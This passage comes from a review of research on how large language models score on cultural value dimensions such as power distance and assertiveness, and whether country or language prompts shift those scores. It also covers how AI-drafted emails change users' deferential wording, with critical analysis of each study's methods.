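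Finally, each model gave arguments for and against every statement and said whether it agreed. Negru and colleagues took the most common of five answers and counted disagreement as the opposite of agreement. For the main comparison, they prompted the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. The Chinese models scored higher on power distance, as Chinese people do on Hofstede's index. The American models generally agreed with banning unpaid internships, and their reasoning described such internships as unequal treatment. The Chinese models tended to disagree, which Negru and colleagues interpreted as acceptance of a privilege that powerful people grant.

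That reading is questionable. Someone could oppose a ban because she thinks students should decide for themselves whether to work unpaid, even if she has no respect for hierarchy. Four human annotators checked a sample of 56 statements. They nearly always agreed that a statement was relevant, but any two annotators' power distance scores differed by 1.16 points on average, on a scale where slightly egalitarian and slightly hierarchical are only 2 points apart. The annotators came from the United States and Europe, so nobody checked how a Chinese reader would interpret the statements.

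A bigger problem is that the main comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models answered differently. Suppose each answer is scored 1 if it is hierarchical and −1 if it is not, the models within each group always agree, and the groups disagree on 8 of the 68 statements. If the Chinese models take the hierarchical side on five of those eight and the American models on the other three, the Chinese average is 0.25 and the American average is −0.25, a gap of 0.5. Over all 68 statements the gap is only 0.06. Leaving out the statements on which the groups agree shows where they differ but greatly exaggerates the size of the difference.

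Negru and colleagues also published averages over all the relevant statements:

| Average, from −2 to 2 | PDI, English | PDI, Chinese | MAS, English | MAS, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3 | −0.52 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.65 | −0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the power distance averages are below zero, so all four models lean towards equality in both languages. With each model in its home language, the American models average −0.31 and the Chinese models −0.235. This gap of 0.075 is about 2% of the scale, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, both American, is more than five times as large. DeepSeek in Chinese is more egalitarian than GPT-4.1 in English. Switching DeepSeek from English to Chinese also made it significantly less hierarchical, the opposite of what one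 would expect if the Chinese language brought out Chinese attitudes.

In LLM-GLOBE's open scenarios, the Chinese models scored 0.08 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 1% of the scale, and the paper reported no difference. Negru and colleagues found nearly the same thing on their full set of statements. The two studies appear to conflict mainly because Negru and colleagues based their headline result on a selection of those statements.

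The two studies also differ in subject. A debate about the Electoral College is about how a country should distribute power, while LLM-GLOBE's scenarios are about what to do about a particular boss or rule. A model could be egalitarian about one and deferential about the other. The small gap LLM-GLOBE found between American and Chinese models also depends on its uncertain correction for answers in Chinese. A moderate difference therefore remains possible, though neither study establishes one.

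A scale from research on individualism gives similar results. Tang, Zeng and Dong (2025), in *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, gave eleven models a 32-item questionnaire that divides both individualism and collectivism into an equal ("horizontal") and a hierarchical ("vertical") form. Horizontal individualists want to be independent, and vertical ones want to win. Horizontal collectivists value harmony among equals, while vertical ones value duty and obedience to the group's authorities. Vertical collectivism is the closest to power distance. Each form has eight items answered from 1 to 5, so its score runs from 8 to 40, with 24 as neutral.

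Only two of the eleven models, Qwen2.5 and Moonshot-v1, scored higher on the vertical items than on the horizontal ones. Both are Chinese, but the other two Chinese models, ERNIE 3.5 and GLM-4-9b, scored higher on the horizontal items by a wider margin than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o did. On vertical collectivism alone, the four Chinese models averaged 26.0 and the six American ones 26.8, which is no real difference. Each model's scores come from a single run, the one closest to its average over ten runs. Moonshot-v1's answers were not very stable, with a correlation of only 0.43 between repeated runs.

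In both studies, Qwen 2.5 gave more hierarchical answers than most of the other models. DeepSeek, ERNIE and GLM-4-9b, also developed in China, did not, so the developer's country is a poor predictor of a model's answers.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) is a larger study that compares ten Chinese and ten American models with several thousand Chinese and American respondents. The models answered a questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions on ethics. All twenty models answered more like the Americans. Neither questionnaire measures power distance, but the result is evidence against the idea that models simply share the values of the country where their developers work.

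### What masculinity can stand in for

Hofstede's framework has no assertiveness dimension, so the closest measure it offers is masculinity (MAS). Most of the models in CDEval scored low on it, and GPT-4 chose the masculine option 32% of the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for cooperation, care for the weak and quality of life. In the debate study, no model had an average MAS score above zero. The two tests suggest that models tend to prefer care to competition, or at least don't prefer competition.

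A MAS score doesn't measure how forcefully a model thinks people should treat one another. The masculinity statements in the debate study include one that prisons should focus on rehabilitation instead of punishment and one about the gender pay gap. People can hold views on either subject gently or aggressively. If the junior engineer refuses to sign the roof design because she is worried about the people who will live under it, her concern counts towards femininity on Hofstede's scale, but her refusal counts as assertive on GLOBE's. The two measures also agree only loosely across countries.

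MAS scores also show no clear difference between American and Chinese models. In the debate study, the Chinese models averaged 0.18 points higher than the American models in their home language, but only because Qwen scored 0. DeepSeek scored below the American average.

### Scales closer to assertiveness

Vertical individualism is somewhat closer to assertiveness. It covers competition and status, with items such as "Competition is the law of nature", and someone who strongly agrees with that is probably comfortable with some toughness. All eleven models that Tang and colleagues tested scored lower on it than on horizontal individualism, so their answers favored independence over winning. The Chinese models averaged 26.0 and the American ones 24.7. But people can compete without being confrontational. For example, an engineer can compete hard for promotion by never contradicting her boss.

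The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey separates power distance from assertiveness more cleanly than Hofstede's does. It asks people to rate 57 values as guiding principles in their lives. According to *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), the orientations it measures include hierarchy, which means accepting unequal power as legitimate, and mastery, which means getting ahead through ambition and self-assertion. Zhang and Han's *Do AI Models Have Values?* (2026) measures cultural value orientations in 30 models. Mastery still combines self-assertion with success and capability, so a model could score high because it admires hard work.

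Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, used a related set of Schwartz's values. They asked people how closely various replies to everyday questions matched their own thinking, and worked out which replies appealed to people with which values. They then asked 44 models to rate the same replies. Most models scored low on power and achievement. The low power scores fit the egalitarian results from the other tests, and the low achievement scores fit the low MAS scores in CDEval.

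Personality questionnaires come closest to measuring assertiveness directly. The Big Five Inventory-2 has 60 items on five broad traits, each divided into three facets. Assertiveness is a facet of extraversion, along with sociability and energy. Its four items concern being assertive, being dominant, influencing people and letting others take charge. Two are reverse-scored, so a researcher can separate a model's leaning toward assertiveness from a habit of choosing high numbers, which GLOBE's three "as is" items don't allow.

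A Chinese team gave this inventory to five chatbots, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and the French Le Chat, and published the results in Royal Society Open Science. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), an article on a Hungarian technology site, the chatbots took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and the language alone measurably changed the traits in their answers. This change is relevant to assertiveness only if it appears in the assertiveness facet. A model that scores 2.5 on assertiveness, 3.2 on sociability and 3.6 on energy would have an extraversion score of 3.1, which looks average despite the low assertiveness.

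Newer models tend to score close to the human average on extraversion. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o scored 3.15 out of 5 and GPT-5 scored 3.10, compared with a human mean of 3.18. All three OpenAI models in that study scored about 0.6 points above people on agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) also found that seven models described themselves as more agreeable than 70 people did. People who score low on agreeableness are often quarrelsome, so high scores suggest that models present themselves as unaggressive. High scores don't rule out firmness, because a kind person can still refuse a request.

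AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026) found that chat models shared the broad traits of high conscientiousness and agreeableness, but that model families differed on the narrower facet of assertiveness. Even a facet score reflects only how a model describes itself, so a chatbot that calls itself gentle could still advise the engineer to stand her ground.

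### The results side by side

Scores from these frameworks can't be converted into one another, as Didenko and colleagues stress, so only the directions are comparable. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

| Study | Models and language | Instrument | Power distance | Assertiveness or nearest measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-GLOBE | Four US models in English, four Chinese models in Chinese | Open scenarios on GLOBE's dimensions | All low, no clear gap | US models higher, but this depends on a language correction |
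| Wang and colleagues | 17 models, with GPT-3.5 also in German and Chinese | Two-option scenarios | Most low, Baichuan2 near the middle | MAS: most low |
| *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* | Three US models in English, two of them also in Chinese and Arabic | VSM13 | No Chinese models, ranking of regions unreliable | MAS: ranking of regions unreliable |
| Negru and colleagues | Two US and two Chinese models, each in English and Chinese | Debate statements | All low, Chinese models very slightly higher | MAS: Chinese models slightly higher because of Qwen |
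| Tang and colleagues | Six US models, four Chinese, one French | Individualism scale | Vertical collectivism: no clear gap | Vertical individualism: Chinese models slightly higher |
| *Made-in China, Thinking in America* | Ten US and ten Chinese models, each in English and Chinese | Moral values and World Values Survey questions | Not measured directly, all models closer to Americans | Not measured |
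| *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* | Three US models | Big Five Inventory | Not measured | Extraversion: GPT-4o and GPT-5 close to people |

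## Do these leanings appear in advice and choices, and do they affect users?

People ask chatbots how to deal with a boss or have them write the email, but rarely give them questionnaires. A model's questionnaire answers only weakly predict its free-text answers, so researchers have to test its advice separately. Several groups have done this, and a few have also measured how using a model to write or think affects people.

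### Ten answers to one dilemma

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) had 17 models choose one of ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas from CDEval and give a reason. Each answer represented one of the ten clusters into which GLOBE sorts its 62 societies, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia. OpenAI's o3 wrote the answers from cluster descriptions, without naming the clusters. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its own cluster and differed from the other nine. The researchers balanced the order of the answers.

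A model with no preference would choose each cluster's answer 10% of the time. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. They chose it 20.2% of the time on average, from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Germanic Europe followed with 12.4%, sub-Saharan Africa with 11.5% and the English-speaking cluster with 11.3%. Answers from the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) and Eastern Europe (5.6%) were chosen least often. The Nordic answer was also the most common choice in each of the seven areas of life, including work (20.6%).

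Rahman and Salam interpret this as a preference for egalitarian solutions based on consensus. GLOBE's "as is" scores for Nordic Europe are low on both power distance and assertiveness. But future orientation (planning and saving for later) fits the choices at least as well. In GLOBE's 2004 results, Nordic and Germanic Europe are the two clusters that score high on it, while Eastern Europe and the Middle East are among the three that score low. The models may simply tend to choose answers that plan ahead. The choices show no clear pattern on assertiveness, because GLOBE's two most assertive clusters are Germanic Europe, which came second, and Eastern Europe, which came last.

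The study also has no human comparison. People in Lagos or Warsaw who read the same ten answers might also pick the Nordic one 20% of the time, perhaps because o3 writes better Nordic advice than Eastern European advice. All the dilemmas were in English.

### Why citing a dimension is not favoring it

The most common dimensions in the models' reasons were loyalty to family and close groups (38.2% of reasons), performance orientation (37.1%) and future orientation (35.0%). Assertiveness appeared in only 5.2%, and in no more than 11% for any one model. About 88% of the reasons included at least two of the nine dimensions, so if dimensions were chosen at random, each would appear in roughly a fifth of the reasons.

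(The paper's abstract gives a figure below 3% for assertiveness, because it counts something else. If 100 reasons cite two dimensions each and five of them include assertiveness, then assertiveness appears in 5% of the reasons but makes up only 2.5% of the mentions.)

Rahman and Salam suggest that the models are averse to confrontation, but the count can't establish this because it doesn't record whether a reason is for or against assertiveness. A model might advise the junior engineer to mention the snow load privately because a confrontation would embarrass her department head. That reason would count as citing assertiveness, even though it is a reason against being assertive. If the model instead tells her to refuse to sign because the roof has to be safe, the advice is forceful, but the reason is about performance. Likewise, Claude 3 Sonnet cited power distance in 48.6% of its reasons,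 which could be true of a model that defends hierarchy or one that keeps objecting to it.

The 5.2% could also be due to CDEval's choice of scenarios. They follow Hofstede's dimensions, which don't include assertiveness, so few of the dilemmas may depend on how forceful someone should be.

### Advice for 36 countries

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, tested whether models adapt their advice to a country. They prepared 50 two-option dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions, most of them with help from GPT-3.5, and told five models to choose one option. In one version of each prompt, they asked the model to imagine that it was "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries. In another, they wrote the prompt in a language closely tied to the country.

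For each model, they correlated the countries' published scores with the share of advice on one side of the dimension, and reported how accurately the model separated high-scoring from low-scoring countries. They concluded that models can tell opposed values apart but don't consistently apply the difference when giving advice. Here are the results for the country prompts. The last row, which isn't in the paper, shows the accuracy of putting every country in the larger group.

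| | PDI, correlation | PDI, accuracy | MAS, correlation | MAS, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −0.49 | 83% | 0.19 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | −0.11 | 86% | 0.24 | 75% |
| Command R+ | −0.11 | 75% | 0.02 | 72% |
| Gemma | −0.24 | 78% | 0.26 | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 0.14 | 72% | 0.16 | 75% |
| Same guess for every country | | 69% | | 64% |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look because 25 of the 36 countries have a PDI above 50 in the scores the study used, so calling every country hierarchical would be right 69% of the time. GPT-4o's 86% corresponds to 31 countries, a real improvement, but Llama 3's 72% is only one country better than that baseline. The evidence that models can distinguish high from low power distance is therefore decent for the two GPT models and weak for the others.

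The correlations do support the second half of the conclusion. With 36 countries, a correlation weaker than about 0.33 could easily be due to chance, and only GPT-4's correlation for PDI is stronger than that.

GPT-4's negative correlation is also puzzling. If the share counts hierarchical advice, GPT-4 tended to recommend more deference for egalitarian countries such as Denmark than for hierarchical ones such as Malaysia. If it counts egalitarian advice, GPT-4 adapted in the right direction. Kharchenko and colleagues treat higher correlations as better performance, which implies the first reading, but the second seems more plausible because GPT-4 separated the countries fairly well. Someone would need to rescore the answers to find out which is right.

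All five models favored cooperation over competition, the low-masculinity (low-MAS) side, regardless of country. Most models in CDEval did the same. Some of the adaptation to countries was also caricature. Command R+, answering as a Russian, told the user to abandon American social media and drink vodka with friends.

### Deference and directness in conversation

Three smaller studies come closer to the junior engineer's situation, though each has a problem with how it measures deference or directness.

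Gao, Shimizu and colleagues, in *Cultural Adaptability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, wrote Japanese workplace scenarios for a Japanese model (LLM-jp), two American ones (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) and two Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4). Each model answered each prompt 50 times in Japanese. On the power distance scenario, which was about responding to advice on seniority, GLM gave the most hierarchical answers, followed by Qwen. GPT-4o and Llama also leaned towards hierarchy, and LLM-jp leaned that way less.

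These results conflict with most of the evidence on GPT-4o and Llama, probably because of the scoring. The researchers used software that detects emotion in Japanese text, and counted a positive tone as respect for authority and a negative tone as support for equality, so a cheerful answer about a junior employee correcting her manager would count as hierarchical. The masculinity results are no more usable, because the researchers define a positive tone as rejecting gender roles in the paper's key, but interpret GPT-4o's positive answers in the discussion as a sign that it captured Japan's competitive culture.

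*Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* tested GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen on scenarios about identity, language and face (the public standing people try to protect for themselves and others). The Western models were more direct, while the Chinese models used more indirect strategies that rely on context. GPT-4 changed its style when prompted in Chinese, so language rather than developer may explain part of the contrast. Directness also differs from assertiveness as GLOBE defines it.

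Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, separated style from content more carefully. They combined six situations, such as giving critical feedback, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee, to make 48 short conversations. Each had five possible replies that carried the same message in different styles. Twenty-four people from eight countries chose the reply most appropriate by their own norms. Five models then had to pick a suitable reply for each country, and a pick was correct if it fell within the range that the country's raters found acceptable.

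The models averaged 64% for the United States and for the Netherlands, 52% for Japan and 49% for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. However, each country had only three raters, and the range of accepted replies widens as they disagree more. In the paper's example, a range from 1.25 to 2.67 makes replies 1, 2 and 3 all correct, so a random pick would succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% if all three raters had chosen the same reply. Disagreement among a country's raters can therefore raise the models' score for that country. The scores also cover topics like accepting food and talking about achievements, and only one of the 48 conversations is about critical feedback between a boss and an employee.

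### Writing to a boss with suggestions

To study how model output affects people, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o for completing their sentences.

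The suggestions supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'. They also made the two groups' writing more alike. The average similarity in meaning between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where identical texts score 1. With suggestions, the Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' unaided writing more than the Americans' moved towards the Indians', though both effects were small.

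For the most relevant result, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written each email. The classifier was right 82.9% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time in both cases, so the suggestions removed most of what the classifier had used to tell the groups apart.

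It may have used apologies and titles, or the reasons people gave for taking leave, but this is unknown. Agarwal and colleagues didn't score the emails for deference or assertiveness. They gave participants a short values survey that includes power and conformity, but only to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed. They also warn that a direct, informal tone could cause conflict with superiors in hierarchical societies. This worry is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it.

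### Apologetic drafts and direct drafts

A newer trial did measure something close to deference. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one asking for a favor, one disagreeing with the supervisor and one refusing a task. Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could edit a draft by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the two drafts was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic.

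The drafts differed a lot. In the favor scenario, the writer wants last-minute leave for a friend's wedding. In the direct draft, the writer says that missing it "is truly not an option for me", while in the apologetic draft, the writer refers to "this selfish request". Sakai and colleagues counted indirect phrases, apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained significantly more of these markers. The table shows how the count changed when people had a draft.

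| Change in markers per 100 words | Direct draft | Apologetic draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups moved much further when the draft clashed with their own country's style. Copying explains most of this difference, which Sakai and colleagues describe as a stronger influence of mismatched drafts. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final email came from the draft. If the apologetic draft has 12 markers per 100 words and everyone sends it nearly unchanged, someone who would have used 11 markers moves by about 1 and someone who would have used 7 moves by about 5, although the draft influenced both equally. In the study's statistical model, each extra marker in a person's unaided email reduced the later change by 0.93, close to the reduction of exactly 1 that pure copying would produce.

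Copying still matters in practice, because the supervisor receives the email either way. But the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers chose the scenarios and drafts with the greatest contrast in style, and nobody sent an email. They also analyzed only people who requested a draft both times, which excluded 36% of the eligible Americans and 3% of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to express what they really felt.

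The marker count measures deferential wording, so this trial shows that AI drafts can make an email to a superior sound more or less deferential. The count doesn't measure power distance, since a person can write "I humbly ask" out of habit while thinking that bosses have too many privileges. It doesn't measure assertiveness either, since the junior engineer can raise her count by using an apologetic draft and still refuse to sign the design. Counting how many people softened or dropped their objection would have been more informative.

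### Do users' values move as well?

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values instead of wording. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, one after another, in which someone's own interests conflicted with obligations to others. After each dilemma, they filled in part of a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything or promote any values.

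Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which they handled without AI.

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which in Schwartz's system combines achievement with power over people and resources. This is the closest any of these trials came to measuring a change in attitudes to dominance. But Rahman and colleagues didn't analyze power separately, so participants may only have come to value achievement more. One dilemma concerned authority, with a stepfather pressing an 18-year-old to study law against his wishes. The researchers kept everyone's advice but didn't score whether it told him to obey.

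Users moved up on self-enhancement, even though most models in earlier tests scored low on power and achievement. If users had absorbed the models' values, as is commonly assumed, they should have moved down. The earlier tests used different models and tasks, and the conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, which may itself have affected users. Still, a model's score on a values test is evidently not a safe guide to how it will affect the people who talk to it.

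### From an email to a culture

Researchers have shown that models often favor egalitarian options and that the models' drafts and suggestions change how people write to a superior. Many also expect that people who use AI constantly will come to treat authority differently. Sakai and colleagues describe how this could happen as AI changes the style of emails, recipients adjust their idea of a normal email, and norms change over time. They add that they measured only the style of emails from one session.

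Some evidence suggests that AI can affect more than wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which using a language model changed the views people expressed and made their writing more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people's survey answers moved towards a model's bias after they wrote with it. These findings make a lasting effect on attitudes to authority more plausible. But an opinion on one issue may be easier to change than a habit learned over years of dealing with parents, teachers and bosses. Only one trial covered here checked whether an effect on values lasted into the next task, and it found that the effect had faded.

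None of these trials followed anyone beyond a single session, and testing for a lasting effect would take months. Researchers could give an AI email assistant to one group of employees but not to a similar group, then take it away and compare how both groups write to their managers unaided, how they answer survey questions on power distance and assertiveness, and how often they speak up in meetings.

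## Do the prompt's language or a named country bring answers closer to the survey?

A company that wants its chatbot to answer more like people in China can translate the questions into Chinese or add a country prompt such as "You are an average person from China". Many studies change both at once, or use the language to stand for the country, so their results don't show which change made the difference.

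A crossed design separates the effects of language and country by testing every combination. Luther and Brown did this with six models. GPT-4o's PDI, for example, was 36.75 in English with no country named. Translating the questions into Chinese raised it by 28.5 points, and adding a Chinese country prompt in English instead raised it by 46. Doing both raised it by 41.5, less than the country prompt alone. A researcher who had tested only the first and last combinations might have credited the 41.5-point rise to the Chinese language.

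*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg, Baker and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference point for country prompts. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), Tao and colleagues gave five GPT models ten World Values Survey (WVS) questions in English. The models answered first as an average human being, then as one born and living in a particular country. Without a country, their answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country worked better in the newer models, but it sometimes moved answers further from the survey. Because every prompt was in English, the study couldn't show whether translation would work as well.

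### Ten models in eleven languages

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn made that comparison with ten models available in late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used all 24 value questions from VSM13 and 39 from the WVS, in eleven languages, and paired each language with one country or region. First-language speakers checked the translations. Some prompts were in the local language and asked for a human's answer, without naming a country. Others asked for the answer of a particular nationality, such as a Turkish person's, in either the local language or English. The models answered each prompt 12 times.

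The researchers also asked the models the questions without assigning a perspective, but left those answers out of the main analysis because the models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need it.

For each Hofstede dimension, they correlated each model's scores for the eleven countries with the published scores. The table shows the average correlations across the ten models.

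| | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDI | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| MAS | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Average of six Hofstede dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average of 23 WVS questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Changing only the prompt's language did not bring answers on power distance closer to the survey, and adding the local language to a prompt that named a country made the match worse. The correlation of 0.62 is only slightly above the level of about 0.60 below which a correlation across eleven countries could easily be due to chance. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.46 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3.

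Translating the prompts changed the models' answers, but not in the direction of the survey. Answers to the PDI questions about respecting the boss and being consulted varied about twice as much across languages as across English prompts naming different countries. The average PDI was about 14 points lower in Chinese than in English, though China's published score is 40 points higher than that of the United States. When the models answered in English as Chinese and American people, their PDI was about 29 points higher for China.

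Some of the variation between languages probably comes from the translations. The English WVS item is about "having casual sex", the German one is about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one is about sex outside marriage. A model could answer these differently without any change in attitude.

A model could reach a correlation of 0.62 without detailed knowledge of the eleven countries. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have the three lowest PDI scores in the set. A model that gave these three the same low score and the other eight the same high score would have a correlation of 0.83 with the published scores. The average model therefore did worse than a crude rule that Western countries are egalitarian and all others are hierarchical.

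### The countries that answers stay close to

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also compared the models' answers to the 23 WVS questions with people's answers in each country. The models' answers were closest to those from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, whatever the prompt. When the prompt used the local language only, the average correlations with these four countries were between 0.68 and 0.75, and no other country's exceeded 0.35. Japanese people answered these questions much as Germans did, so Japan is less of an outlier in this group than it seems.

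Naming a country or group in the prompt rarely overcame this pull. When the models answered in English as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.20 with those of people in India and 0.72 with those of Americans. The prompts for an Arab person were the only exception, and even then the answers in English were closer to Iran's (0.67) than to Egypt's (0.48).

Most of the 23 questions concern sex, religion, science or the economy, so this closeness doesn't establish anything about power distance. A question outside that set comes nearer. It asks respondents to choose up to five of eleven qualities that children should learn at home, one of which is obedience. On average, 24% of people in the eleven countries chose obedience, compared with 6% of the models' answers. The difference was largest for Egypt, where 56% of people chose it but only 11% of the answers for that country did. (Obedience comes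 last in the list, which may have cost it some choices.)

### China and the United States

Luther and Brown gave VSM13 to four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models in English and in Chinese, with no country prompt, an American one or a Chinese one. Each model answered 20 times per combination. The researchers asked about "the average person" instead of the respondent so that the models would answer every question. The constant in the VSM13 index formula cancels out of the differences in this table.

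| Difference in PDI | Chinese minus English, no country | China minus US, in English | China minus US, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −57.5 | −0.3 | −4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.5 | 44.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | −11.8 | 79.8 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0 | −4.3 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −12.8 | 21.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 5.9 | 37.3 | 12.0 |

With country prompts in English, the gap between China and the United States averaged 37.3 points across models, close to the published 40. But only GPT-4o individually came near the published gap. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 doubled it, DeepSeek-V3.1 halved it, and the other two models showed essentially none. Reporting only the average would therefore make country prompts seem to work well when most models were far off.

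Luther and Brown found that GPT-4.1's overall profile was closest to China's when it answered in Chinese without a country prompt. Their crossed design also showed that its answers in Chinese were hierarchical whichever country was named: its PDI was 93 without a country, 96.5 as a Chinese person and 94.25 as an American. The match with China is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4.1 has learned how Chinese people answer.

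China's published score for masculinity (MAS) is only 4 points above that of the United States. In English, five of the six models put China 16 to 70 points higher.

Luther and Brown base their main results on the total distance from a country across all six dimensions. By this measure, both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under every prompt. Translating the questions into Chinese reduced the six models' combined distance from China by 15%, while adding an English country prompt for China reduced it by 30%. These totals depend on the fitted constants, so they are weaker evidence than the differences in the table.

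### Why France is a useful test

A second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), gave VSM13 in English to eight models, including Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. It used six country prompts and collected 50 answers to each question. These are the eight models' average PDI scores, next to Hofstede's published scores.

| Country prompt | Models' average PDI | Published PDI |
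| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 | |
| United States | 34 | 40 |
| France | 27 | 68 |
| India | 62 | 77 |
| China | 64 | 80 |
| Iran | 64 | 58 |
| Japan | 65 | 54 |

The models' average power distance scores seem to divide Western countries from the rest. Luther and Brown conclude that the models reflected real survey responses well on power distance, with democratic countries scoring lower than non-democratic ones, but the averages don't support this. The models scored India and Japan, which are democracies, about the same as China and Iran.

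The problem is clearest for France. Its published score is higher than Japan's, but seven of the eight models put it below Japan, and Mistral Large gave the two countries the same score. Across all six dimensions, every model was closer to the United States than to France when answering as a French person.

Some gaps between countries were also far too large. GPT-5 scored 101 when answering as an Iranian and 10 as an American, a gap of 91 points, compared with 18 in the published scores.

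Country prompts reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance fell by 24%, but Llama 3.1's rose by 38%. Luther and Brown give 31% and 27% because they divide by the distance after the country prompt instead of before it. Small changes in these totals are weak evidence, because GPT-4.1's PDI without a country was 22 points higher in the second study than in the first, even after removing the different constants, though both studies used the same English prompts.

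### Saudi and American personas

Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers described 12 Saudis and 12 Americans, matched on age and gender, and had JEV answer VSM13 for each of them in English and Arabic. They also asked the questions without describing anyone. In 15 of 16 combinations of language and prompt format, those default answers were closer to JEV's answers for the Americans than to its answers for the Saudis.

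The PDI gap between Saudi and American personas was 36.8 points in English and 26.0 in Arabic. To find out why, Asseri and Asseri tested every combination of question language and instruction language, with the persona description included in the instructions. They measured the share of the published difference between the countries that JEV reproduced across all six dimensions. Arabic questions lowered this share by 29.5 percentage points, while Arabic instructions lowered it by only 3.9, which could be due to chance.

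The power distance gap between the Saudi and American personas was 10.8 points smaller in Arabic than in English, and most of that difference comes from one item, the statement against giving a subordinate two bosses. In English, the Saudi personas' average answer was 0.30 lower than the Americans', meaning that they agreed more. The PDI formula multiplies this by 25, which adds 7.5 points to the gap. In Arabic, the two groups answered alike, so the item added nothing. There is only one official Arabic translation, so the cause could be the Arabic language or how the translator phrased this statement.

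Asseri and Asseri also show how a model can move towards a country and still describe it badly. Let **h** be the list of published differences between the two countries on the six dimensions, and **d** the list of differences in the model's answers. They compute

share = **d** · **h** / |**h**|²

discrepancy = |**d** − **h**| / |**h**|

The share measures how far the model moved in the right direction, while the discrepancy counts every error. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with published differences of 10 and 0, and the model produced 8 and 6. Its share would be 80%, but its discrepancy would be 63% because it produced a difference on the second dimension, where the published difference is 0.

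JEV's results in English were similar, with a share of 87% and a discrepancy of 62%. JEV made the gap in indulgence (how freely people enjoy life) nearly three times too large and reversed the gap in long-term orientation. In Arabic, the share fell to 62%, but the discrepancy was about the same, at 60%.

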